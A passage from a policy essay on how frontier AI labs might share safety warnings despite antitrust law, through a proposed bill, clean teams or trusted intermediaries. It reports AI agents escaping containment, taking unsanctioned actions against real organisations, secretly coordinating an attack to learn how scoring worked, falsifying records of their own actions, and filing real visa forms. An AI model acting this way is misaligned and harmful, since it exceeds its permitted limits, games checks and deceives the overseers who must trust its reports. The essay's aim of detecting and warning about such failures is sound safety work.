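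The European Union's rules are broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's guidelines on horizontal cooperation, revised in 2023, exchanging commercially sensitive information can be an infringement in itself, whether rivals communicate directly or through a third party, and a single disclosure can be enough. A lab operating in Europe should therefore leave its launch date out of a warning, even if it would mention the date only once. EU law is more permissive toward joint research, particularly between companies that contribute complementary skills or assets.

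### The Schiff–Banks bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on 23 July 2026. The bill, whose House companion is H.R. 9914, would protect both exchanging warnings and agreeing to slow down, but on different terms.

**Covered risks.** The bill lists six things that an AI system might do or undergo:

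- A hostile state such as China steals, distils or weaponises it, in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- It substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- It disrupts critical infrastructure.
- It substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down.
- It improves AI capabilities autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
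- It is vulnerable to unauthorised access that would benefit a hostile state or create one of the other risks.

The list covers a system's potential to do these things, including during training and testing, so no harm has to occur first. The evaluation case fits the second item, although a plaintiff might dispute whether a result on a harmless stand-in task shows "substantial" help with a weapon. The near-miss case fits the fourth, which expressly includes unauthorised activity by the AI itself. The bill is therefore clearer about containment failures than the Forum's agreement, which does not mention near misses.

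Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it. The definition allows other purposes that make up no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action. A lab that warned its rivals partly to delay their launches would fail this test if a court thought that motive substantial.

The bill also rules out price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotting and exchanging price or cost information under the pretext of safety. The list does not include launch dates, but a lab would struggle to show that it needed to reveal one.

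**Internal controls.** A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. This is meant to keep warnings from the managers who set prices and launch dates. The clause doesn't define reasonable controls, but a clean team would be an obvious choice. If the recipient fails to meet these requirements, only the recipient loses protection under this clause, so its failure doesn't expose a careful sender to liability.

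**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that relies on it must prove that it probably acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. The bill would not stop anyone from suing, and a lab might have to produce its internal messages to win. The exemption would give the lab a much better argument, but the lab would still need to keep good records.

**Notice to the Justice Department.** A lab would not need to notify anyone before sharing a warning. Labs that agreed to delay or limit a model would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. The notice would be exempt from public records requests. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the labs, even if they had acted in good faith, but would have to show that their actions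 were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. An exchange that spread dangerous biological methods among too many people might meet that test.

The bill deals only with antitrust law. If the lab in the near-miss case told its rivals why the alarm took 40 minutes, the bill would not stop someone later harmed by another of the lab's agents from using that account as evidence of negligence.

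Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026, and antitrust experts were still debating whether there should be an exemption at all. Senators had also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that they had secured a narrow one earlier in the year, but it had not become law either.

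### The cybersecurity precedent

The bill's supporters often point to cybersecurity, where companies once had the same fear. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". It gave companies the two agencies' view of the law, but it could not bind a state or a private plaintiff.

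Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under its antitrust clause, private entities do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other against a cyber threat. The exchange must serve a cybersecurity purpose and help to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat to an information system. According to an article in Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain of it.

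Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 act already covers some exchanges between AI labs. The argument is stronger for the near-miss case, because an agent that gets through a gap in a network threatens an information system, and describing the gap could help others close it. The act wouldn't cover the evaluation case, because a model that helps novices with laboratory work doesn't threaten any computer.

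The Schiff–Banks bill is stricter than the 2015 clause in that it requires an exclusive purpose and internal controls and puts the burden of proof on the company. It is also broader, because it covers agreements to hold back a product, while the 2015 clause protects only information and assistance. Much of the opposition in autumn 2026 was to allowing those agreements.

### For and against an exemption

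Supporters of legislation argue that only Congress can protect labs from private and state lawsuits, and that researchers who find an urgent risk can't wait for a lawyer to study the facts. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google, trade groups and advocacy organisations among the bill's backers. It presents the bill mainly as a response to distillation, reporting that Chinese labs used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. Distillation is a good reason to let labs share evidence about attackers, but it does little to justify agreements to delay a launch.

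Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a narrower request in a September 2026 essay urging labs to slow down together. He wrote that the government need not join their discussions but should issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the company did not think it needed to wait for an exemption to begin safety work.

Other experts want guidance but no exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, contains seven answers from antitrust specialists on whether AI companies that slow or coordinate their rollouts for safety need special protection. Only one was open to a formal exemption, while several welcomed guidance. One respondent said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, but thought prompt replies to requests for review letters might help.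 Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can update a statute that technology has made outdated. A third thought ordinary antitrust law would be adequate, perhaps with the help of a review letter, but had limited confidence in today's agencies.

The sample was only seven unnamed respondents, and they were asked about slowing down. Someone who rejects an exemption for coordinated rollouts could still accept one for warnings, so the answers are weak evidence about support for a bill limited to information sharing.

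The most hostile critics suspect the labs' motives. FTC chair Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulation would keep out new competitors and protect the leading companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, although they too want safety talks and propose a way to structure them. Republican senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

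The suspicion is reasonable when labs ask to limit what they sell. It is less convincing when a lab reports how an agent escaped, because the report gives the lab no obvious advantage and may embarrass it. But Ferguson's point about newcomers also applies to warnings, since a smaller rival has less time to prepare if only six large companies hear about dangers early. The case for an exemption would be stronger if the exemption covered only warnings and required the exchange to admit smaller developers.

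### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

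Much of the plaintiffs' evidence was public. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several labs about the pressure not to slow down alone. This was apparently the petition, signed by more than 1,200 employees, described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs object to an agreement among rivals, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

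An agreement is doubtful on these facts. Executives who publicly approve of an idea have not necessarily committed their companies to anything, and courts have held that rivals don't violate Section 1 merely by acting alike. The case is also about slowing down, not exchanging safety findings.

Suppose a lab privately warns five rivals about an evaluation result, and three of them then postpone their next models. Each of the three may have decided alone, for good reasons. But a plaintiff could point to a confidential message followed by several delays, which is stronger evidence of an agreement than a public essay and some friendly replies.

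The Schiff–Banks bill might not help the labs. It would protect the message, but it would protect an agreement to delay only if the labs had notified the Justice Department first. Labs that believed they were acting separately would have had no reason to do that, so they would lack the defence if a court later inferred an agreement from their behaviour.

Labs can reduce this risk by sharing the warning but deciding separately how to respond. The sender can describe the danger and the test without suggesting what anyone should do about a launch. Each recipient can then run its own test, make its own decision and record its reasons, without telling the others its plans.

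## Can clean teams carry findings between labs?

When companies planning to merge have to study a rival's secrets without using them to compete, many set up clean teams. A clean team could check that a lab's dangerous finding is sound and turn it into advice that reveals little about the model. But merger agreements usually keep research staff, who are best able to judge the finding, off these teams. No frontier lab is known to have used a clean team to pass a safety finding to a rival.

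### Why merging companies use them

To judge what a company is worth, a buyer may need to review its contracts, costs and research plans. If the two companies compete, the same documents would help the buyer undercut the seller. They remain independent businesses until the deal closes, and if it collapses they must keep competing after one has read the other's files. FTC staff therefore advise companies to share as little as they can and to leave sensitive material to clean teams and outside consultants.

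Merging companies can get into trouble for sharing too much information even when regulators don't object to the merger. The FTC once left a hair transplant company's merger unchallenged but charged the company because its chief executive had repeatedly exchanged details of price floors, discounts and expansion plans with the other company's chief executive.

### What a typical agreement requires

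Two agreements from British takeover bids contain the usual clean team rules. Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) covers a possible offer by the investment firm EQT for Intertek, a testing and inspection company. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Clean Team Confidentiality Agreement* (2024) covers a bid by three investors for Hargreaves Lansdown, an investment platform.

The companies first agree on what counts as sensitive. Under the Intertek agreement, the company that discloses a document decides in good faith whether only the clean team may see it. The test is roughly whether the information is non-public, commercially sensitive and likely to influence the recipient's strategy. The agreement's examples include prices, customer contracts, trade secrets, and unannounced research programmes and their results. An evaluation of an unreleased model would easily qualify.

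Each company then names its members, and the other has to consent. If it doesn't answer within 12 hours, its consent is assumed. Members must need the information for the deal, and they must not work on pricing, sales, marketing, or research and development where the companies compete. The two sides can agree to exceptions in writing. The Hargreaves Lansdown agreement lets someone who does such work join if their employer keeps them out of decisions in those areas for a time. Employees on both teams sign a statement accepting the rules.

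Clean team members read the documents in a separate repository, often an online data room, that their colleagues cannot access. FTC staff also suggest preventing members from downloading or emailing the documents.

When a member needs to share something with a colleague outside the team, external competition lawyers review the draft and remove or aggregate whatever is still sensitive. Under the Intertek agreement, information that cannot be made safe this way stays inside the team. The Hargreaves Lansdown team may report its conclusions to the investors' managers if it masks the sensitive data behind them. Labs would need a similar rule, because a warning is a conclusion drawn from data that the recipient must not see.

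If the deal fails, clean team members stay out of commercial roles for a set period, which is 12 months under the Intertek agreement and at least six months under the Hargreaves Lansdown one. They also return or destroy the documents. Intertek and EQT must do this within ten working days, except for copies they must keep by law or that remain in automatic backups. FTC staff recommend that bidders also destroy their own analyses of the data.

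### When the safeguards are missing

In July 2021 the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025), EP put confidential information in an online data room without adequate limits on who could read or use it. Two days after the companies signed, a Verdun employee responsible for sales and marketing used information from the data room to suggest changes to EP's prices. EP also sent daily operating reports to sales staff and executives at Verdun and its sister company, XCL.

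A clean team would have excluded that employee. The three companies paid $5.6 million to settle the case. The FTC called this the largest US penalty ever for gun jumping, which means taking control of a business before the merger review ends. Much of the complaint was about Verdun and XCL controlling EP's drilling and spending, so the penalty doesn't show what careless sharing alone would cost.

The European Commission also found that the telecoms company Altice and its acquisition target, PT Portugal, had no clean teams or other safeguards for PT Portugal's information, according to *Altice/PT Portugal* (2018), an account of the decision by the law firm Freshfields. National Law Review's *EU General Court Clarifies Rules on Gun Jumping* reports that the court accepted the companies' information exchanges as evidence against Altice, but that it did not discuss the missing clean team. The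 ruling therefore leaves open how much a clean team would have helped.

The law firm Kramer Levin warns that written procedures offer little protection if companies ignore them. It also cites *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth*, a case in which filtering by lawyers worked. A company in merger talks answered its partner's questions about prices in general terms, and sometimes held back details because its lawyers would not let it share more. A federal appeals court could not see how a reasonable jury would find this closer to conspiracy than to innocent research for the deal.

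Companies can also use clean teams when no merger is planned. Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* (2024) explains that the European Commission accepts them in its guidelines as a safeguard for other exchanges between competitors. Team members must not be involved in commercial operations, and the companies should keep minutes of their meetings and a list of everyone who sees the information.

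### A clean team for the evaluation case

The 2025 cross-evaluation covered only released models, and Felstead suggests the labs may have feared more scrutiny from regulators for including unreleased ones. A clean team might ease that fear in the evaluation case, where the result comes from an unreleased model.

If each of five rivals sent three people to study the result, 15 people would read the sender's elicitation method. One joint team of four would be safer:

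- a biosecurity scientist, to judge how closely the stand-in task resembles the dangerous one
- a specialist in model evaluations, to judge the elicitation
- a statistician, to check the trial
- an outside competition lawyer, to clear everything that leaves the team

The first three could come from universities or from the labs' safety staff, provided they don't build models and have no say in prices or launches. All six labs would approve them in advance.

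The team would read the trial plan, the results for each participant, a sample of the transcripts and a description of the elicitation. The sender would leave out the model's size, training data and release date, because the team can check the result without them. Reading the transcripts is worth the extra time, as Rodriguez and colleagues' re-examination of the earlier laboratory trial showed.

The team would then send one paragraph to named safety staff at each rival:

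> In a controlled trial, novices succeeded at a harmless stand-in for hazardous laboratory work between 1.5 and 3 times as often with a frontier model as without it. The team has read the records and considers the result sound. Written biology tests are a poor guide to this kind of help, so a lab with a similarly capable model should consider running a hands-on trial with its strongest elicitation methods. The team will tell each lab, once, whether its planned trial would probably have detected the effect.

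A clean team could help most with the offer in the last sentence. A rival submits its test plan, and the team, which knows the sender's method, answers yes or no on whether the plan's elicitation is strong enough. The rival can learn that its elicitation is too weak without learning what it lacks. The limit of one answer matters because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities, so a rival that kept revising its plan and asking again might work out the method.

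The paragraph gives a range instead of the exact figure of 2.25 and doesn't identify the lab, but if no released model fits the description, rivals would guess that a new one is coming. FTC staff warn that companies have to redact more carefully when a market has only a few well-known players. A clean team can protect the elicitation method fairly well, but it can't hide that the model exists.

The paragraph also does not mention launches, to avoid an antitrust claim. The safety staff who receive it should keep it from the managers who set launch dates. If the staff's own trial then reveals a danger, they can take that result to the managers, who will be acting on facts about their own model. But a hands-on trial can take weeks, and a manager who has to delay a model that long will want to know why, so the safety staff would need authority to order a trial without explaining what prompted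 it.

### A clean team for the near-miss case

In the near-miss case, a clean team of two security engineers and a lawyer would be enough. They would read the network logs, the test environment's settings and the alert that led staff to stop the agent. Suppose the agent got out through a server that was only meant to supply software packages. The team's report could be three sentences long: "A test agent reached the internet through a package server. Check that yours rejects all other traffic. The first sign was a burst of requests to unfamiliar addresses."

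This team would be easier to staff, because security engineers seldom set prices or design models. It would also be less necessary, since the three sentences contain hardly any trade secrets and the lab's own engineers could send them directly, on a form its lawyers had already approved. A clean team would be worth the trouble if the cause lay in the agent's training, because somebody would then have to read what the lab had rewarded the agent for and work out which part of the lesson applied elsewhere.

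The clean team would offer little protection against lawsuits. If a court orders a company to hand over clean-team documents, the Intertek agreement requires it to warn the other side first but doesn't let it refuse. A lab worried about being sued over its slow alarm might withhold the full timeline from the team, making it harder for the team to advise other labs on detection.

### Where the merger model fits badly

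Merger agreements exclude research staff from clean teams because, like sales staff, they could use what they read. This is a problem for AI labs because the people who can judge an elicitation method are often the people who could use it to build a better product. Outside experts and retired lab staff would avoid the conflict. But labs usually give outside experts limited access, so they may have little experience with the newest models, and a retired researcher's knowledge dates quickly. Someone who left a lab in the past year might be the best choice, if the other labs trusted that the person had no remaining loyalty to it or shares in it.

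The period away from commercial work causes a different problem. A merger's clean team breaks up when the deal closes or fails, but labs keep competing and finding new dangers. A researcher who joined a team every four months, and was barred from commercial work for 12 months each time, would never get back to building models. A standing team with full-time members would make more sense than one with researchers on loan. The bar could perhaps be shorter than in some mergers, because rivals catch up so quickly that an elicitation method may lose much of its value within half a year.

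Clean team members can destroy every document within ten days and still remember a trick that takes one sentence to explain. This is a risk for the recipient as well as the sender. Finnegan, a law firm, notes that a company accused of taking trade secrets may have to show that a rival's confidential information did not contaminate its own development. If a lab's employee sits on the clean team and the lab later starts using a similar method, the lab would want dated records of its own work and proof that the employee had no contact with the developers. If the team consists of outsiders, no employee has read the method, and the lab's defence is much simpler.

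Researchers also change jobs. Under the Intertek agreement, the companies promise to keep clean team members out of commercial roles. A member who resigned would still owe confidentiality, but a new employer would not have promised to keep them out of those roles. Six labs could agree to keep one another's former members away from model development for a few months. But that agreement would itself restrict competition for workers, so the lawyers would have to draft it narrowly.

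Legal review would be the biggest obstacle in an emergency. The Intertek agreement came five days after the two companies' confidentiality agreement, and the gap for the Hargreaves Lansdown agreement was three days. A delay like that would probably do little harm in the evaluation case, where the rivals' own trials would take weeks, but in the near-miss case another agent could find the same way out on the first day.

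Labs could avoid most of this delay by signing the agreement and approving the members before anyone has a finding to share. Each report would still need clearance, but a pre-approved template could reduce that to a few hours. It might have fields for the type of danger, the size of the effect (as a range), the kind of test that found it and the check that other labs should run. The lawyer would only have to confirm that the report contained nothing else. Just Security notes that startups have fewer resources for legal review, so smaller developers might benefit most. The template should also include a line or two of free text, even though this takes longer to clear, because an unfamiliar danger may not fit the fields.

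Each of these changes would make the clean team less like the ones used in mergers. A permanent group of outsiders serving all six labs would effectively be an intermediary.

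## Can a trusted third party pass on the warning and keep the secrets?

An outside body could read a lab's records and tell that lab's rivals only what they need to know. Several organisations already have the access to do this. But they work under agreements with individual labs, and none is known to have a duty to warn one lab about a danger it found at another.

A trusted third party can test models itself, investigate an event after it happens, or collect findings from labs and alert the other labs, and each job needs different access.

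| Job | What the intermediary sees | What it may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The model, often before release, and whatever the lab explains about it | Results, within its agreement with the lab | Taxpayers, donors or the lab |
| Investigating | Logs, transcripts and staff, for one event | Findings within an agreed scope, after the lab's redactions | Donors or the lab, unless a government does the work |
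| Collecting and alerting | Short reports from many labs | Alerts that leave out the sender's name and secrets | Taxpayers or members' fees |

### Government and independent testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the major labs, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and switches off some of their safety filters to find out the most they can do. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's.

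A government tester may hold results from several competitors at once, so it could notice before any of them that a danger was spreading. It would have good reason to keep quiet, though. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the information that the two institutes might give their foreign counterparts into three tiers:

- Evaluation standards and definitions of an incident are safe to share by default.
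- Detailed evaluation methods need case-by-case judgment, because they may include ways of eliciting dangerous abilities. So do the results of pre-release tests once the model is out.
- Test results for a model that is still unreleased should stay with the institute, or go only to particular trusted allies. The same applies to detailed reports of cyber incidents at labs.

The institutes depend on the labs' goodwill, since a lab with no legal duty to share could stop if an institute passed its secrets on. The evaluation case clearly belongs in the most restricted tier, and the near-miss case probably does too if the report is detailed. Thurnherr was writing about sharing with allied governments, which don't sell competing models, so the argument for withholding information from rival labs is stronger. But she thinks less detailed incident reports might be shareable, and that the tiers could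 change if governments gained the power to demand information.

Independent evaluators also draw public conclusions from confidential evidence. METR, a nonprofit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see. An intermediary could do the same in a warning to rivals, so they would know how much they were taking on trust.

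Apollo Research, an evaluator that tests models for scheming, advised Anthropic in 2025 against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Rivals learned of this because Anthropic published the advice when it launched a later version of the model. If a lab did not publish such advice, an evaluator bound by confidentiality could do little to warn anyone else.

AISI had more freedom when its own testing went wrong. On 28 July 2026 it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Muncaster reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions and traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ended the tests and published a technical report with five possible contributing factors. One, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, was that nobody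 had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Any lab can check its own test instructions for the same omission without learning how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its models. But the institute named both models, and labs will consider that when deciding whether to confide in a tester.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An investigator studies one event in much more depth than a tester could. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a hacking test to tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked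 mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only in small experiments.

METR got access by agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. The agreement set seven questions and limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis, worth about $400,000.

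OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers could therefore tell whether a secret affected the findings without learning what it was.

Other labs could use several of the findings immediately. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so a lab could look for impossible tasks in its own tests and remove them. It could also check whether its agents can exchange messages through any service they share, and stop assuming that an agent's transcript is accurate. OpenAI had asked METR to examine whether the test's design contributed to the behaviour, and METR's answer may be the most useful part of the report for OpenAI's rivals.

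The report is less useful for understanding causes. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. One researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the agreed scope didn't let METR pursue this. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. A rival can learn from the report what to look for, but not which change to its training would prevent the behaviour or which fixes work.

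METR acknowledges two further weaknesses. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and it admits that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its main conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted this required by law if necessary.

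METR published its report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. That was quick for an investigation of that size, but far too slow for a warning. Researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have used such boards too. If OpenAI's staff noticed this in May, a two-line alert then might have helped rival labs more than the full report did in August.

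### Collecting reports in Washington

A body that only collects reports and sends alerts doesn't need to enter a lab or run its models. The US government began building part of such a system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that models had acted outside their instructions during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

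The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding that developers disclose incidents involving their models, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, adds that the force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties. The force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process.

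Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in training and testing. According to Hoefer, the guidance says a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant without being told to and thereby defeats limits set by its operator, even if this affects no one outside the developer. A "control near-miss" stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

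By these definitions, the near-miss case is an incident because the agent got through a barrier. It would have been a near miss in the federal sense if, for example, the agent had found the gap but staff had stopped it before it got through. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an escape that does no damage, so a lab using their terms would file the same event as a near miss. An intermediary that receives reports from several countries should therefore ask what happened and leave classification until later.

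The guidance creates reporting channels to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Hoefer expects the accumulated reports to show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them, but doesn't describe any duty for the agencies to alert other labs. An agency that waits for a pattern also needs many reports, even though a rival lab could act on a single one.

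A collector also can't pass on what a lab hasn't noticed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October.

### The labs' own standards body

The labs are planning a private alternative. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, describes it as modelled on the self-regulator for American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the labs first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that they now hoped to launch the body without that oversight, by the end of the year or early in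 2027.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (Li, 2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, gives the fullest description of the body. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models, or how it would divide that work with the US government's center.

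Reporting rules would be a natural place for a duty to warn rivals, but Li doesn't mention one. The plan also doesn't initially cover Meta or many developers of open models, and some people in the industry fear it will become a barrier to newcomers. Sending alerts to these companies, even if the standards didn't apply to them, would make the body more useful and, after the Agri Stats settlement, probably easier to defend in court.

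### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made separate promises to the White House. Their September 2026 accord contained four commitments without dates. In December the White House published deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

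All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the five commitments requires a company or its auditor to tell another lab anything. The federal framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it, so outsiders could not check whether it included a duty to warn.

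Auditors might still become useful intermediaries if the companies share them. Six companies form 15 pairs. If each company hires a different auditor, no auditor can compare any two of them. If two auditors serve three companies each, each auditor can compare 3 pairs, which covers 6 of the 15. A single auditor could compare all 15, but it would also hold all six companies' secrets, and its contracts would have to let it use what it learned at one client to protect another. The companies could add such a clause while they are still negotiating with auditors.

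### Objections to giving an intermediary this much trust

An auditor has a financial reason to please the lab that hires it. An unpaid evaluator has a similar reason if it needs the lab's permission to return, as METR's admission shows. Labs could reduce the financial pressure by paying a fixed levy several years in advance and letting the intermediary choose each lab's auditor. Only a legal right of access would remove the pressure to stay welcome. These pressures are less of a problem for warnings than for public verdicts, because an unsigned alert to five security teams does little to embarrass the lab that supplied it. A danger that would oblige every lab to delay its products is a harder case, because all the paying members might prefer silence.

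Espionage is a serious worry for testers. Thurnherr warns that every additional holder of sensitive information makes a leak more likely. A body that kept six labs' elicitation methods would be a better target than any one lab, but it doesn't need to keep them. Its staff can read the most sensitive records on the lab's premises, as METR's investigators did, and leave with only their conclusions. A collector can work from a one-page form and delete the details once every lab has closed the gap. A tester with access to unreleased models can't avoid the risk as easily, and needs security as good as the labs' own.

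The third party's staff, like members of a clean team, may later join a lab and take what they know with them. The people best qualified for the work often already have ties to the industry. Li's list of possible scientific advisers to the planned standards body includes Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's center. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Banning anyone with such ties would exclude much of the available expertise. It would be more practical to publish the ties, keep each person away from the records of labs they are connected to, and require a few months away from model development before they join a lab.

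Government misuse is the objection with the most recent evidence. In April 2026 the US center's new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has since stopped publishing its research, and an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reports that the administration asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the government could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, which is true but doesn't make its findings more independent.

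A lab might instead fear that officials would use its reports against it. FTC chair Ferguson, whose agency can sue companies, is a vice chair of the task force that wants incident reports. A law could bar enforcement agencies from using reports made to an intermediary, but neither Hoefer nor Aydogan mentions any such protection accompanying the October demand. Until that protection exists, a private collector is the better choice for near misses, provided that no single lab controls it. Government testers remain better placed to examine how models could help with weapons, where the details are dangerous no matter who has them.

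### The evaluation case: testing without telling

A clean team could tell rivals about the evaluation result only by revealing that somebody had a strong unreleased model. A tester with access to every lab's models can avoid this by adding the hands-on laboratory trial to the tests it runs on all of them and telling each lab only how its own model did. The sender's rivals could then guard against any similar danger in their own models without learning what the sender found.

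The trial would need about 324 people, compared with about 540 for five separate trials. Each group needs about 54 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. A shared trial needs six groups, one for each of the five rivals' models and one comparison group with only the internet. Separate trials would need ten, because each would have its own comparison group. If the work took eight weeks, as in Hong and colleagues' study, the results could still arrive before some rivals released a comparable model. A lab about to launch would need an earlier and vaguer warning.

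Rivals might guess that a new test was added because another lab had reported something. The tester could make this harder to guess by adding tests on a fixed schedule, whether or not a lab had reported anything. It also couldn't use the sender's elicitation method on a model running on a rival's servers, because the rival could read the prompts. It could instead develop its own method, using the sender's result to judge how strong it had to be.

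All this depends on one sentence in the tester's agreements that lets it use what it learns from one lab to decide what to test at another. By Thurnherr's reasoning, an institute that did this without permission could lose the labs' cooperation. The institute would share very little, since each lab would receive facts about its own model. This also makes an antitrust claim hard to construct.

### The near-miss case: an alert within a day

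A collector is enough for the near miss. Within hours of stopping the agent, the lab would send a short form describing how the agent gained network access and what sign revealed it. A security engineer at the intermediary would ask any necessary questions, check the answers against a sample of the logs, and send the alert to all six labs. The lab that reported the problem would also get the alert, because rivals could identify it if it were missing from the list.

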